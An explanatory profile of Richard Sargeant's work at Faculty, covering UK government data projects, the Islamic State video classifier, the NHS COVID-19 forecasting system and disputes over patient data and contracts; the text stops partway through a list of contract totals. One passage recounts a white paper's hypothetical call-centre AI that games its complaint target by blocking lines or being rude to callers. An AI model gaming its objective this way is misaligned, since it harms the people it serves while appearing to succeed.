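# Richard Sargeant at Faculty: AI and data work for the UK government

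## Sargeant's role at Faculty and his case for data science in public services

Richard Sargeant is a management consultant and former UK government official who was an executive at the London artificial intelligence company Faculty from 2016 to 2021. Faculty does data science, which uses statistics and machine learning (programs that improve at a task with experience) to find patterns in a client's data and make predictions that inform decisions. Its customers included government departments and the National Health Service (NHS). Before joining Faculty, Sargeant spent several years in government trying to get officials to use data about their own services, and he made a simpler form of much of his later argument there.

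### Career and titles

According to *Richard Sargeant*, a profile by Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, Sargeant advised on policy in the Treasury, where he ran the Gowers Review of Intellectual Property. He also worked in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit and headed UK public policy at Google. He then became a founding director of the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Cabinet Office unit that moved public services online. There he led the work on performance data, including the Performance Platform (a set of public dashboards) and the Digital Service Standard (the tests an online service had to pass). He held a fellowship at the Centre from 2014 to 2016.

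Sargeant moved from GDS to the Home Office as director of digital and data transformation. *Richard Sargeant*, a speaker biography from the technology publisher O'Reilly for its October 2019 conference, credits him with overseeing the second most advanced in-house machine learning capability in government. Speaker biographies tend to flatter their subjects, and this one cites no ranking or measure to support the claim. It does suggest that he had overseen machine learning work inside a department before he began selling it to government.

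Sargeant was Faculty's chief commercial officer before he became its chief operating officer. O'Reilly's conference biography (2018) gives him the first title, and O'Reilly still used it in October 2019. He had changed posts by 27 January 2021, when he appeared as chief operating officer on a podcast in *Regulating Digital*, a series from the London law firm Slaughter and May. *Richard Sargeant*, the biography from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which he joined in November 2021, lists him as chief operating officer for the whole period from 2016 to 2021, presumably because BCG applied his last title to all his years at Faculty. Angie Ma, one of Faculty's founders, was also chief operating officer at some point, according to Faculty, which gives no dates for her. The Cambridge profile doesn't help date Sargeant's change of post, since it describes him in the present tense as both a BCG partner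 and Faculty's chief commercial officer.

O'Reilly described Sargeant's job as helping senior leaders in a variety of sectors use AI effectively. Neither of his titles made him head of Faculty's government work. In October 2019 Faculty (2019) announced that Tom Nixon, formerly head of strategy at the Department for Education, would set up and lead a new government practice.

### Faculty and the public bodies around it

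Faculty began in 2014 as Advanced Skills Initiative, a fellowship that retrained people with doctorates for commercial data science. It later traded as ASI Data Science and took its present name in February 2019. Its services have stayed fairly constant: strategy advice, custom software, and training. The Digital Marketplace's *FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED*, its entry in the government's catalogue of technology suppliers, advertises more than 100 AI solutions across government, a count that includes advisory work as well as software. In 2020 Marc Warner, the chief executive, said the private sector made up about 80% of the business. In January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty for a reported price of more than $1 billion.

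During the COVID-19 pandemic, Faculty built dashboards and forecasts with NHSX, which Future Care Capital's *The NHS, AI and Our Data* (2020) describes as the unit set up to lead the NHS's digital transformation.

The other was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the government on data and AI. The press release *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*, from November 2018, described its job as looking for gaps in the rules, agreeing good practice, and advising ministers where policy or regulation needed to change. Its first projects were on the use of data to shape what people see online and the potential for bias in decisions made with algorithms. Sargeant joined its board for two years from 26 November 2018. Slaughter and May still introduced him as a board member in 2021, so he must have stayed beyond that term. His seat gave him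 a say in advice on AI while he worked for a company that sold AI, which was a possible conflict of interest. The board closed on 9 September 2023, according to the government's page for the *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021).

### Better information for decisions

Sargeant's longest-running argument is that officials decide badly when they lack facts, and that somebody in government usually has the facts already. He made it to civil servants in the *Action 13 case study* (2014), a government paper on management information. "You wouldn't buy a car without a dashboard," he said, and he thought people running services for millions should have one too. Officials were already getting data "in enormous quantities", so rather than supply more, his team hired designers to pick out what was essential and present it so that a busy person could take it in. The team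 was also trying to get online services to collect the figures automatically, so that analysts could stop typing them into spreadsheets.

The following month, Government Digital Service's *The Performance Platform* (2014), a post on the GDS blog, described in more detail how information got lost. The post has no named author, but it ends by inviting readers to follow "Richard" on Twitter, so Sargeant very probably wrote it. Staff compiled reports by hand and circulated them by email, so anyone not on the right list never saw them. A routine request could take days, and bad news took longer. When a report arrived, it might run to sixty pages and still leave the reader unsure what to do.

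The remedy was a platform that collected the figures automatically and showed them to everyone, the public included. To officials nervous about publication, the post offered three reasons for courage:

- Bad news is better known early, when someone can still fix it.
- The figures will often be good, and publishing them is a way to show that.
- Hardly anyone outside would be looking, since public service performance is "a minority interest sport".

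The last of these is refreshingly honest, though it sits awkwardly with the idea that public scrutiny would improve services.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built about a dozen dashboards in 2013, each of which took specialist skill and a good deal of time. GDS reported releasing 83 in one day in May 2014. Trendall (2021), in *Final performance*, counted 777 services on the platform when the government closed it in March 2021. These figures show that supply grew, but not whether the dashboards changed managers' decisions.

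Sargeant's fullest statement from the Faculty years is his January 2021 interview with Rob Sumroy, then head of Slaughter and May's technology group, on the firm's podcast *Regulating Digital*. The podcast was aimed at companies and their lawyers, but his main example came from the NHS. Faculty was working with the health service on a data store that combined more than 100 sources. Different parts of the NHS had collected this data for years, and Sargeant called the result an "archipelago". Nobody could easily use the data as a whole to improve patients' outcomes or to send oxygen, ventilators and protective equipment to the hospitals that most needed them.

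This is the same argument as the one for dashboards, but with higher stakes. The manager in 2014 needed to know how a single service was doing, while hospitals and planners in 2021 needed facts held by dozens of separate organisations. Data science adds prediction, which the 2014 post had already mentioned as a hope ("perhaps even to forecast future trends"). In the interview Sargeant gave reasons why joined-up data should help hospitals, but no measurement of how much it had helped them.

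In 2021 Sargeant put less emphasis on publishing data than he had in 2014, when the case for showing the Performance Platform's figures to the public was prominent. He told Sumroy that when people talk about opening up data, they tend to think of data sets on the government's public site, data.gov.uk, but that the value had come instead from connecting important operational data across services and parts of government, whether or not anyone published it. He liked the UK's draft national data strategy because it rested on practical purposes and did not treat open data as "an article of faith". The two positions are compatible, since the Performance Platform was also meant to get figures to officials who could not see them.

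He also thought data was hard to trade because its value depends on the system that uses it, meaning the models, the method, and the way an organisation builds the results into its daily work. People often treat data as an asset like gold or oil, he said, but moving half a data set elsewhere does not move half its value. If he is right, a public body will achieve little by buying a model or publishing a data set unless somebody also changes the process that the prediction is meant to inform.

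### Cheaper and faster services

Sargeant's evidence on cost is thinner. The only figure comes from his years at GDS. A blog post of 2 April 2014 under his name (spelt "Sargent") reported that the cost per transaction had fallen 10% in real terms while more people used digital services. The figure supports putting services online, but it is not evidence about machine learning, and Sargeant did not present it as such.

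*Superhuman Resources*, a white paper that the law firm Slaughter and May published with ASI Data Science in June 2017, makes the general claim that AI saves money. Sargeant wrote it with Warner, Nick Robinson of ASI and five of the firm's lawyers, so its views are joint ones. Written for company boards and senior executives, the paper says AI was "already driving down the cost of doing business", improving decisions, and making services more personal and responsive. It argues that a learning system can digest far more data than a team of people, faster and more consistently. One public service example is the emergency department, where a system might help staff diagnose patients sooner. The paper has plenty of such illustrations, but gives no before-and-after costs for any service.

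The paper is better on how a saving can go wrong. It describes a hypothetical call-centre system meant to minimise complaint calls. The designers expect the system to learn to solve customers' problems, but it might equally learn to keep the line busy, or to be so rude that nobody rings back. Either would count as success on the designers' measure. A government department that buys a system to cut its workload runs the same risk, and most of its users cannot go elsewhere.

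The paper classed bad design of this kind under failure to perform, the first of its six risks. The others were discrimination, vulnerability to misuse, malicious repurposing, privacy and social disruption. The paper turned these risks into ten questions for boards. Several were practical, such as whether every significant algorithm has a named owner inside the organisation, whether anyone has rehearsed switching it off, and whether staff can reconstruct how it reached a decision.

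In 2021 Sargeant told Sumroy that it was "a relief" to see AI work grounded in business value after years of "innovation theatre". He mentioned projects that predicted where vegetation would encroach on railway lines, a big cause of delays, and that improved search and rescue helicopter operations. Both could plausibly save time and money, but he gave no figures for either.

### Skills and habits inside organisations

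Sargeant's career is a better guide than his statements to whether he thinks the government should be able to do this work itself. GDS planned for departments to connect their own services to the Performance Platform, with outside firms available if they needed technical help. At the Home Office he oversaw an in-house machine learning team. In 2017 ASI described its purpose as building other organisations' ability to use AI. In October 2019 he and Ma taught a two-day introduction to machine learning at the conference, according to O'Reilly (2019).

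None of that is an argument that departments should employ their own data scientists and rely less on suppliers. He came closest in the podcast when he said that a model only has value once it is part of how an organisation works. His BCG biography takes the idea further, describing him as "passionate" about the "integrated transformation of technology, human systems, and culture" that a large improvement in performance requires.

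His view of what has to change seems to have widened steadily. At GDS he mostly wanted to change the information and how officials saw it. At Faculty it was the data and the model together with the surrounding process, and at BCG it is the whole organisation. The BCG version calls for some caution because it is a consultancy's description of a partner, and consultancies sell organisational change. The Faculty version is in his own words, and it does seem to be a real link between the other two.

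### What stops organisations sharing data

Most of the podcast was about obstacles, and Sargeant said the main one was getting access to data. He attributed this less to privacy law than to data controllers, the organisations legally responsible for personal data, who lacked confidence about what the law already allowed. Technical difficulties added to the problem. He said access between government departments was especially hard and "really is something that needs to be overcome", and that COVID-19 had supplied the urgency to get past this reluctance. Faculty stood to gain from easier access, since it cannot build a model without a client's data. His argument therefore deserves scrutiny, though his observation about data controllers could still be accurate.

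Sargeant also argued that public acceptance of a use of data depended on whether people found its "moral purpose" valid, rather than on regulatory compliance. He thought this explained why people see reusing a passport photograph for a driving licence as common sense, while the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used to grade pupils in 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, caused distress.

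The Ofqual example fits this poorly. Many people accepted the algorithm's purpose, which was to keep grades comparable with other years, but were angry that its method could mark a pupil down because of how earlier pupils at the same school had done. A closer check of its effects on individuals might have saved the algorithm.

Elsewhere in the interview, speaking as a CDEI board member, Sargeant said that when he last counted, there were more than 50 sets of broadly similar high-level principles for ethical AI. He said progress would come from detail, such as specific ways to make an algorithm fair. He complained that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, calls for automated decisions to be explainable but gives very little idea of how. Vague guidance backed by the threat of fines could put organisations off useful work.

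People can already ask an organisation for the data it holds on them, but they often receive PDFs. Open banking rules, which let customers pass their bank data to other firms, require a machine-readable format. Sargeant's more concrete suggestion was to change personal data requests in a similar way, which he thought might spur innovation, though he called the area "very experimental".

Sargeant expected more progress from openness about how organisations use data, and for what purposes, than from new law. He thought this openness would lead to a good deal of self-regulation, and that enforcement "ought to be the exception rather than the rule". The 2017 white paper had likewise urged businesses to act responsibly before legislators felt obliged to step in. But it also set a limit relevant to public services, rejecting as implausible the idea that internal regulation alone would give the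 public enough control where life and liberty are at stake, as in medicine.

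## Faculty's government projects and the evidence that they worked

Sargeant argued that a model has value only once it is part of how an organisation works. This is a demanding test for Faculty's own projects, because an accurate model can go unused, and staff can check a model regularly without changing their decisions. Accuracy, use by staff, and better outcomes for patients or the public therefore each need separate evidence.

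Between June 2021 and May 2022, Faculty built models that estimated infections from traces of the Covid-19 virus in sewage. In a written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner (2023), said the models were for research only and helped to validate existing decisions "rather than drive" them. Faculty has made much larger claims for two other projects, a detector of Islamic State videos and a forecasting system for NHS hospitals.

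### The Islamic State video classifier

In February 2018 the Home Office announced that it and ASI Data Science, as Faculty was then called, had built software to detect Islamic State propaganda videos. The Home Office paid ASI £600,000, according to The Independent's *Isis videos targeted by artificial intelligence that can detect propaganda*. *Home Office*, a chapter from Faculty's book of customer stories, names Tom Drew, a counter-terrorism official, as the person who brought the company the problem in 2017. Sargeant had left the Home Office for ASI by then.

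The plan was for video sites to run the software on each upload before anyone could watch or share it. Speed mattered because a third of all links to a new video appeared within an hour of its release, according to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*. The department mainly wanted to help small sites, since many big companies had already developed their own tools.

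ASI kept the details secret so that Islamic State could not work around them, but the outline is public. It trained the model on more than 1,000 official or semi-official videos, using only the files themselves and no information about who had uploaded them. The software drew on several kinds of signal in the sound and pictures. It also transcribed the speech and classified the words, then combined the signals into a single probability that the video was extremist. Drew thought Islamic State could hardly evade the speech analysis without changing its message, but Wired reported at the launch that the group could dodge the tool easily.

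The software flags a video when that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer innocent videos but misses more propaganda. YouTube's engineers had told the Home Office that they would consider the idea feasible only if the software wrongly flagged no more than five videos in 100,000, so ASI aimed for that. Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018) reports results for about 100,000 files that the model had not seen in training. At the chosen threshold, the model detected 94% of the extremist files and wrongly flagged 0.005% of the others.

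The Home Office turned the second figure into "99.995% accuracy" and said that out of a million random videos, only 50 would need human review. The Home Office and ASI later admitted that this was wrong, according to Channel 4 News' *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*. Fifty is the number of false alarms. Reviewers can't tell which flags are false without looking at all of them, and the number of genuine ones depends on how much propaganda people are uploading:

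| Among one million uploads | If 100 are Islamic State videos | If 10 are Islamic State videos |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 94 | about 9 |
| Missed | 6 | about 1 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 16% |

When propaganda is rarer, a video flagged by the same software is less likely to be propaganda. "Accuracy" is also a poor word for this, because if only ten videos in a million were propaganda, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, more often than ASI's tool. *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), a case study Faculty wrote for the technology trade body techUK, repeats the mistake about review. It says that a site with five million daily uploads would have only around 250 videos to check.

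Even so, human moderators could manage 144 flags per million uploads. It is harder to say whether the error rate would hold up, because 0.005% of about 100,000 files is only about five false alarms. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.012%. Faculty later described a bigger test, on hundreds of thousands of videos downloaded at all hours over several weeks, and said that the Home Office's chief scientific adviser had vetted the method. This makes the average error rate more credible, although the adviser worked for the Home Office, which was Faculty's customer.

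The average could also hide errors on the videos that matter most. A random sample of the internet contains very little footage of the Syrian war. If 1,000 of the million uploads were war footage and the tool wrongly flagged 40 of them, its error rate on war footage would be 4%, while the overall rate could still be 0.005%. Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative website Bellingcat, had already lost research videos to YouTube's automated filters. John Gibson of ASI told Channel 4 News that the company had trained the model hard to avoid this, but that he didn't "know with confidence" whether such footage triggered more flags. Faculty later said the tool distinguished propaganda from news coverage and prayer videos, but again gave no error rate for either.

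Video sites did not use the tool. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that no company had adopted it, even though it was free. Police did use it to find and analyse terrorist material, which was not the use the Home Office had announced, and techUK lists law enforcement as its main user.

Faculty also claims that the classifier had an indirect effect, by proving automatic detection possible and pushing the big platforms to build their own. Matthew Collins, who ran the Home Office's counter-radicalisation programme, supports this, recalling that showing companies a working model turned a stand-off over policy into a technical conversation. The claim seems plausible, but the Home Office said in its launch announcement that many of those companies already had tools. Faculty's account also isn't very reliable on dates. It puts Theresa May's ultimatum to technology companies at the United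 Nations in September 2018 and the press interest in ASI a few weeks later, but the launch was in February 2018.

There is no evidence about the tool's effect on radicalisation. Charlie Winter, a researcher at King's College London, told The Independent that it might keep curious people away from the videos but would not affect committed supporters, who got their material from the messaging app Telegram. Even a count of videos online would be hard to interpret, since Islamic State's output fell sharply in late 2017 because of its military defeats and then recovered before the tool was launched.

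### The COVID-19 Data Store

The NHS project started with much more basic technology. In early March 2020, Warner recalled, senior decision makers worked from printed slides and did some projections by hand in meetings. One briefing put the virus's doubling time at six or seven days when the data showed two or three. Over a fortnight, cases would multiply four or five times at the slower rate, but nearly fifty times at the faster one.

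NHS England and NHSX set up the Data Store that month. Department of Health and Social Care's *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020), a blog post by NHSX's chief executive Matthew Gould and two colleagues, sets out who did what. The data took this route:

1. NHS and public health bodies supplied it. NHS Digital sent data from the 111 helpline and website, for example, and Public Health England sent test results.
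2. NHS England held it in a store that NHS technical teams had built, with Microsoft's support, on the company's Azure cloud service.
3. Palantir, an American data company, provided Foundry, the software for combining and cleaning the different sources.
4. Faculty worked on dashboards, models and simulations that showed officials the current situation and where it might be heading.

Amazon provided further infrastructure, and the consultancies McKinsey and Deloitte also supplied analysts. It isn't quite clear who built which dashboards. Faculty (2020) described visualising the data as its job, while NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store* credits Palantir with building analytical dashboards that Faculty's staff could use. Both companies probably built some, since there were separate dashboards for the public, national decision makers and local NHS managers.

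Part of the work was establishing what the numbers meant. If a patient enters intensive care at 11pm, after the ward round, a hospital could count them that day or the next. Warner told the Inquiry that either choice is sensible, but that in a crisis officials need to know which rule was used for a figure. He said officials kept inviting him to meetings mainly because Faculty had seen these choices across government.

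The dashboards clearly had users. *NHS*, another chapter of Faculty's book, quotes Boris Johnson's evidence to the Inquiry that the daily 9.15 ministerial meetings became known as the "Dashboard meetings". In the same chapter, Simon Stevens, then head of NHS England, recalls that the central dashboard took a week to ten days to assemble. Sargeant also discussed this work of joining up scattered data, and what hospitals might gain from it, when he spoke about the Data Store in his 2021 podcast interview.

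### How the Early Warning System made a forecast

Faculty built the Early Warning System (EWS) to forecast COVID-19 admissions and bed needs up to three weeks ahead for each hospital trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals), each region and the whole country. Its inputs included confirmed cases, calls to 111, past admissions, and data from Apple and Google on how much people were moving around. These can give early notice of admissions because people tend to mix, fall ill, call for advice and take a test before they reach a hospital.

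One trust's figures are small and noisy. If weekly admissions go from 15 to 20, that might be the start of a wave or just a bad week. According to techUK's *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), another case study by Faculty, the EWS dealt with this through Bayesian hierarchical modelling. The model starts with an expectation for each trust, based partly on other trusts in its region (the "hierarchical" part), and revises it as data arrives (the "Bayesian" part).

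A much simpler model than Faculty's, with invented numbers, shows the principle. Suppose that admissions at one trust seem to be growing by 30% a week, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in that estimate) of 10 percentage points. Average growth across the region is 10%, and trusts typically differ from that average by 5 points. The weight on the trust's own figure is then

5² ÷ (5² + 10²) = 0.2

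and the combined estimate is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% a week.

If the trust admitted 20 patients this week, the forecast for three weeks' time is about 30, compared with 44 from its own trend alone. The trust's own figure gets little weight because it is so uncertain. A larger trust with a standard error of 2.5 points would get a weight of 0.8, and its forecast would be about 40.

Borrowing also narrows the range. In the example, uncertainty about the growth rate gives a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 37 admissions, compared with 27 to 67 from the trust's own data alone. But when a trust has an unusual local outbreak, the model's forecasts will be slow to reflect it.

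The EWS showed users an interval around each forecast, its earlier forecasts and the actual outcomes. It also showed how far each input, such as local tests or recent admissions, had moved the prediction, which matters because the right response depends on the cause. John Mansir, a data scientist at Faculty, recalled that the EWS and other models once predicted a spike in a Midlands city, and that officials began to consider a local lockdown. The explanation showed that all the extra cases came from a single hospital. Faculty suggested looking for infection inside the hospital first, and according to Mansir that turned out to be the cause.

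### How accurate the forecasts were

Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* states that the EWS was 112% better at predicting admissions than "a simpler model", but doesn't give the measure or the test period, or identify the simpler model. The figure can't be a reduction in errors, since errors can't fall by more than 100%. If it means that the simpler model's errors were 2.12 times as large, the EWS cut them by 53%, which would be very good. But that is a guess, and almost any model would look good compared with a weak enough one.

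The best outside evidence comes from a test of other models on the same problem. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) used three fairly simple models and public data to forecast admissions for nearly 130 English trusts on 30 dates between October 2020 and April 2021. The average of the three models' forecasts had 29% less error than a forecast of no change at one week ahead, and 24% less at two weeks. The score penalised forecast ranges that were too wide as well as ranges that missed the actual number of admissions.

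The averaged forecasts also gave ranges that were too narrow. At two weeks, their 90% ranges contained the true figure only 76% of the time. One of the three models, which relied on forecasts of future cases, was less accurate at two weeks than assuming no change, and it did particularly badly in early January 2021, just before admissions peaked. Faculty has described using the EWS that month to decide where helicopters should take critically ill patients, based partly on forecasts three weeks ahead.

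The EWS may well have done better than Meakin and colleagues' models, which were fitted to each trust separately, so couldn't use regional patterns, and had fewer kinds of data. But their results make Faculty's story a little less dramatic. According to Faculty, NHS analysts had concluded that useful forecasts for individual hospitals were impossible, yet a university team using public data made week-ahead forecasts that beat the no-change assumption at almost every trust.

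Warner also argued that the system was good because it kept producing forecasts when SPI-M, the government's official modelling group, stopped. Faculty says SPI-M stopped because the uncertainties had become too large. If so, continuing is evidence of accuracy only if the later forecasts were right. The EWS displayed old forecasts against real admissions, so the data for a proper test must have existed.

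### Use by NHS staff

The evidence that the EWS was used is much stronger. techUK reports that it reached 137 trusts and that around 1,000 people either opened it or used its outputs. Faculty's own site has since restated the second figure as "over 1,000 daily users". Warner said that the NHS's incident directors consulted the EWS every day, as one of many sources, when deciding where to move patients and equipment.

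Keith Willett, who directed the national COVID-19 response at NHS England, said the forecasts let his team see likely problems one to two weeks ahead and talk to local leaders before the problems arose. Ming Tang, NHS England's chief data and analytics officer, described daily meetings at which emergency managers and data scientists compared the model with their own experience. Stevens called the work "a distinctive contribution that was not made by anybody else".

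These people knew the system well, and there is little reason to doubt that they valued it. But they were Faculty's customers, and the company collected most of the quotations for its own publicity. Warner was open about this, telling the Inquiry that Willett and Tang had supplied their main comments for a Faculty case study. Their testimony is good evidence that managers used the forecasts to plan, but not of how often a forecast changed a decision or whether the new decision was better.

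### Lives, oxygen and ventilators

In May 2020 Faculty wrote of the NHS data platform that "this work is saving lives", and it later said that the EWS helped frontline staff to save lives. Faculty did not estimate how many, and doing so would be difficult. The EWS covered every trust in England, so there were no hospitals without it to use as a comparison. A comparison over time would have to separate its effect from those of vaccines, new variants, better treatment and lockdowns.

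The claim about supplies is more specific. In NHS England's *The NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, Tang said the EWS had helped supply managers to target oxygen and ventilators "so that no hospital has run out". Faculty's 2022 case study has almost the same sentence. Gould credited the same result to the Data Store as a whole. All three worked on the project or sold it, and none of them published stock levels, delivery records or an example of a shortage that a forecast had prevented. Tang was in a good position to know whether any hospital ran out, but her statement doesn't show whether one would have done so without the EWS.

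Credit for other equipment is just as hard to divide. Faculty says its model informed the allocation of more than a billion items of protective equipment, while Tang credited a separate supply tool with allocating more than six billion. Forecasts also could not create hospital capacity, and by Faculty's own account London ran out of intensive care beds in January 2021, though choosing the right hospitals for transfers may well have helped the patients who were moved.

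Warner's evidence to the Inquiry was more cautious than his company's marketing. He said that Faculty had "relatively limited insight" into exactly how government departments had used its projects, and that it was for the departments to describe the effects. He made an exception for the NHS work, saying he had seen its impact first hand, but he supported this with the testimony, the user numbers and some unnamed awards. The Inquiry later found that the NHS had "only just" coped, according to the headline of Newswav's *Covid-19 inquiry latest*. Good forecasts could have made a real difference in a system that close to failing, and the Midlands hospital is the clearest example of how. But that story comes from a Faculty employee, who doesn't name the city.

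## Disputes over patient data, contract awards and conflicts of interest

Faculty could model demand at individual hospitals because NHS England had gathered data from across the health service and let outside companies work on it. In April 2020, soon after this became public, the campaign group Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy threatened legal action over the use of patient data. By the summer, newspapers were also asking how Faculty had won its contracts and whether its connections in government had helped.

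### Patient data

Faculty and NHS England described the same data using terms with different legal meanings. The table shows the same invented hospital record in each relevant form.

| Form | What an analyst sees | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Jane Smith, born 14 March 1951, with her NHS number and full postcode; entered Hospital A with COVID-19 on 3 April 2020; nine days in intensive care | Yes |
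| Pseudonymised | Patient 7F3K9, female, born 1951, postcode district LS6; same hospital, dates, illness and treatment | Yes, for anyone able to link the code to her |
| Anonymised | A woman aged 65 to 74 in Yorkshire who spent over a week in intensive care in spring 2020 | No, if nobody could reasonably work out who she is |
| Aggregated | Hospital A admitted 42 COVID-19 patients that week, of whom 11 went into intensive care | Usually not, though a count of one or two can give someone away |

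Pseudonymised records are useful because the code that replaces each patient's name lets an analyst follow one person from a positive test to a hospital admission. That detail also creates a risk that patients will be identified. A neighbour who knew when a woman went into hospital could probably find her record without knowing her code.

UK data protection law covers information about people who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Pseudonymised records therefore remain personal data for an organisation that can trace the codes back to patients, while truly anonymous data falls outside the law. It is less clear whether coded records are personal data for a company that receives them without the key. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, accepts that the same records can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

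In its statement of 22 May 2020, Faculty wrote that "all the data in the data store" was anonymous. Later in the statement, it wrote that the NHS had "pseudonymised, aggregated or anonymised" the data before sharing it with Faculty. It added that none of the data it used included "personal" patient information, which it explained as "identifiable" information.

NHS England contradicts the first of these claims in its privacy notice. The version from about mid-2022 states that the store "holds personal data" on patients' diagnosis and treatment, in pseudonymised form. NHS England received some records with identities attached, including test results and intensive care data, and replaced the identities with codes before uploading them, so it could still identify the patients. It also listed its legal grounds for processing health data, which it would not have needed if everything in the store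 had been anonymous, and it relied on a notice from the Health Secretary that set aside the duty of confidence to patients.

The second claim is better supported. NHS England lists Faculty's access as "Pseudonymised/Aggregate/Anonymous", almost exactly Faculty's wording. Faculty's staff had honorary contracts with NHS England, which used them when outsiders needed direct access to data. The staff may well have had no realistic means of identifying anyone, and there is no evidence that they tried. But that defence is narrower than saying the whole store was anonymous, and Faculty's statement would have given a patient reading it the wrong idea.

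Foxglove objected to the secrecy of the arrangements as well as the risk of identifying patients. Paul's *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty* quotes its director, Cori Crider, complaining that nobody outside had seen the contracts or the data-sharing agreements: "We don't know what they're permitted to do with [the data]." This complaint would be reasonable even if the anonymisation were perfect, because a company can improve its products using data that identifies nobody.

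Faculty replied that the data stayed under NHS control, that it would be destroyed or returned after the emergency, and that the company did not collect or sell data sets. The reply did not cover who would own the models. The government released the contracts in June 2020, under threat of a lawsuit. openDemocracy then reported that Faculty's original terms had given the company intellectual property rights in the work, and that government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed this.

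The Health Secretary's notice expired on 30 June 2022, but NHS England kept processing confidential patient information for COVID-19 purposes under other powers in the same regulations. In November 2023 it awarded a group led by Palantir the contract for a successor, the Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years. The group includes Accenture, Faculty's buyer.

### How Faculty got the contracts

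In its May 2020 statement, Faculty also defended how it had won the NHS work. It said that, because of the urgency, the work was running under an existing contract to help build the NHS AI Lab, a programme for using AI in healthcare. NHSX had awarded that contract after "an open competitive tender process conducted in late 2019".

Public bodies can give a company work in several ways, and people arguing about Faculty often mixed them up:

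- In an open competition, any supplier may bid. Eight did for a contract on online harms that Faculty won in January 2021, according to TED's *Online Harms Data Transformation* (2021), a notice in the European Union's procurement journal. BidStats' *Online Harms Data Transformation* puts its value at £2,380,490.
- A competition can attract a single bidder. The buyer then has nothing to compare the offer with, although the bidder may have kept its price down because it expected rivals.
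- In a direct award, the buyer chooses a supplier without asking anyone else to bid. The law in 2020 allowed this in cases of extreme urgency.
- A buyer can also put new work under a contract it already has. Suppliers may have competed for the original contract, but nobody competed for the new task.

Departments bought most of Faculty's pandemic work through a framework agreement, which is a list of suppliers whose terms the government has settled in advance. Under the one they used, G-Cloud, a department normally compares published services and prices and picks one without inviting bids. The government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2020), labels all such purchases "call-off from a framework agreement" and defines that as either "a mini-competition or direct purchase", so the label does not show whether any other company had a chance to win the work.

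| Work | Value | Awarded | Route | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the NHS AI Lab | £930,000 | 13 February 2020 | Framework call-off | Contracts Finder |
| Research on algorithmic bias for the CDEI | £125,000 | 19 March 2020 | Open competition | Contracts Finder |
| Pandemic's effects on business, for the business department | £264,000 | 20 March 2020 | Framework call-off | Contracts Finder |
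| Further support for the AI Lab | £2,331,398 | 1 April 2020 | Framework call-off | Contracts Finder |
| Data scientists for the housing ministry's pandemic response | £400,000 | 9 April 2020 | Framework call-off | Contracts Finder |

The first AI Lab contract partly supports Faculty's account. Its closing date was 20 November 2019, so the selection began before the pandemic. But the notice lists the contract as a framework call-off. The same register has a separate category for open procedures, in which any interested supplier may bid. Faculty may have used "open" loosely, or meant a competition among suppliers already on the framework.

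Faculty's statement mentions only one contract, although a second, two and a half times as large, had been running for seven weeks when the statement was published. The second contract's closing date on Contracts Finder is 28 January 2020, three days before the UK confirmed its first COVID-19 cases, yet the contract file has "COVID-19 DataCell" in its title. Suppliers could hardly have competed in January for a pandemic data project that did not exist. The department most likely used a purchase it had begun for the AI Lab to pay for emergency work. That may have been a sensible way to get help quickly, but it would mean that Faculty did not win the emergency work in an open tender.

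The department was also slow to publish the contract notices. The notice for the second contract first appeared in September 2020, and the notice for the first contract appeared in late November, more than nine months after the award. Government guidance was to publish within 30 days.

#### The £400,000 contract

The notice on Contracts Finder shows that the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government was the buyer of the £400,000 project. Some accounts wrongly name the Department of Health. An amended notice from August 2020 left the value unchanged.

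Sources disagree about whether the contract was put out to competition. Paul describes a competitive bid round in which Faculty was the only bidder. Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data* says no other firm was asked to bid, because the government had waived the normal requirements to save time. The notice is consistent with either account.

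Faculty's proposal, *Supporting COVID-19 Response* (2020), offers the ministry a team at prices from the company's G-Cloud listing. Buyers on G-Cloud do not usually ask for bids, so Privacy International is probably right that the ministry asked no other company to bid. The ministry would not have needed a waiver, however, because buying without bids was an ordinary way to use the framework. The ministry said in its defence that it had an "urgent need" for more analysts.

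The proposal also gives a better idea of the work than press reports did. These concentrated on credit scores, utility bills and social media, all of which Faculty might have to analyse under the contract. The proposal mentions neither credit scores nor bills. Its two tasks were to analyse written reports on how local areas were coping and to find out from social media what was worrying the public. Faculty planned the equivalent of 2.7 full-time staff for two weeks and 3.9 after that. If the ministry spent the full £400,000 on that team over the contract's 13 weeks, it paid about £1,650 per person per day. The published copy omits the actual rates, and without a rival offer it is hard to tell whether this was good value.

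#### The running totals

Newspapers published several totals for Faculty's government work, and they are easy to confuse because the number kept rising:

- Around the start of May 2020, Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining* gave seven contracts in 18 months, worth about £280,000.
- By 2 June the count was nine contracts since 2018, worth at least £1.6 million, according to Pharmafile's *AI firm that worked with Vote Leave awarded contract* (2020).
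- In July, The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m* put the value at about £3 million.

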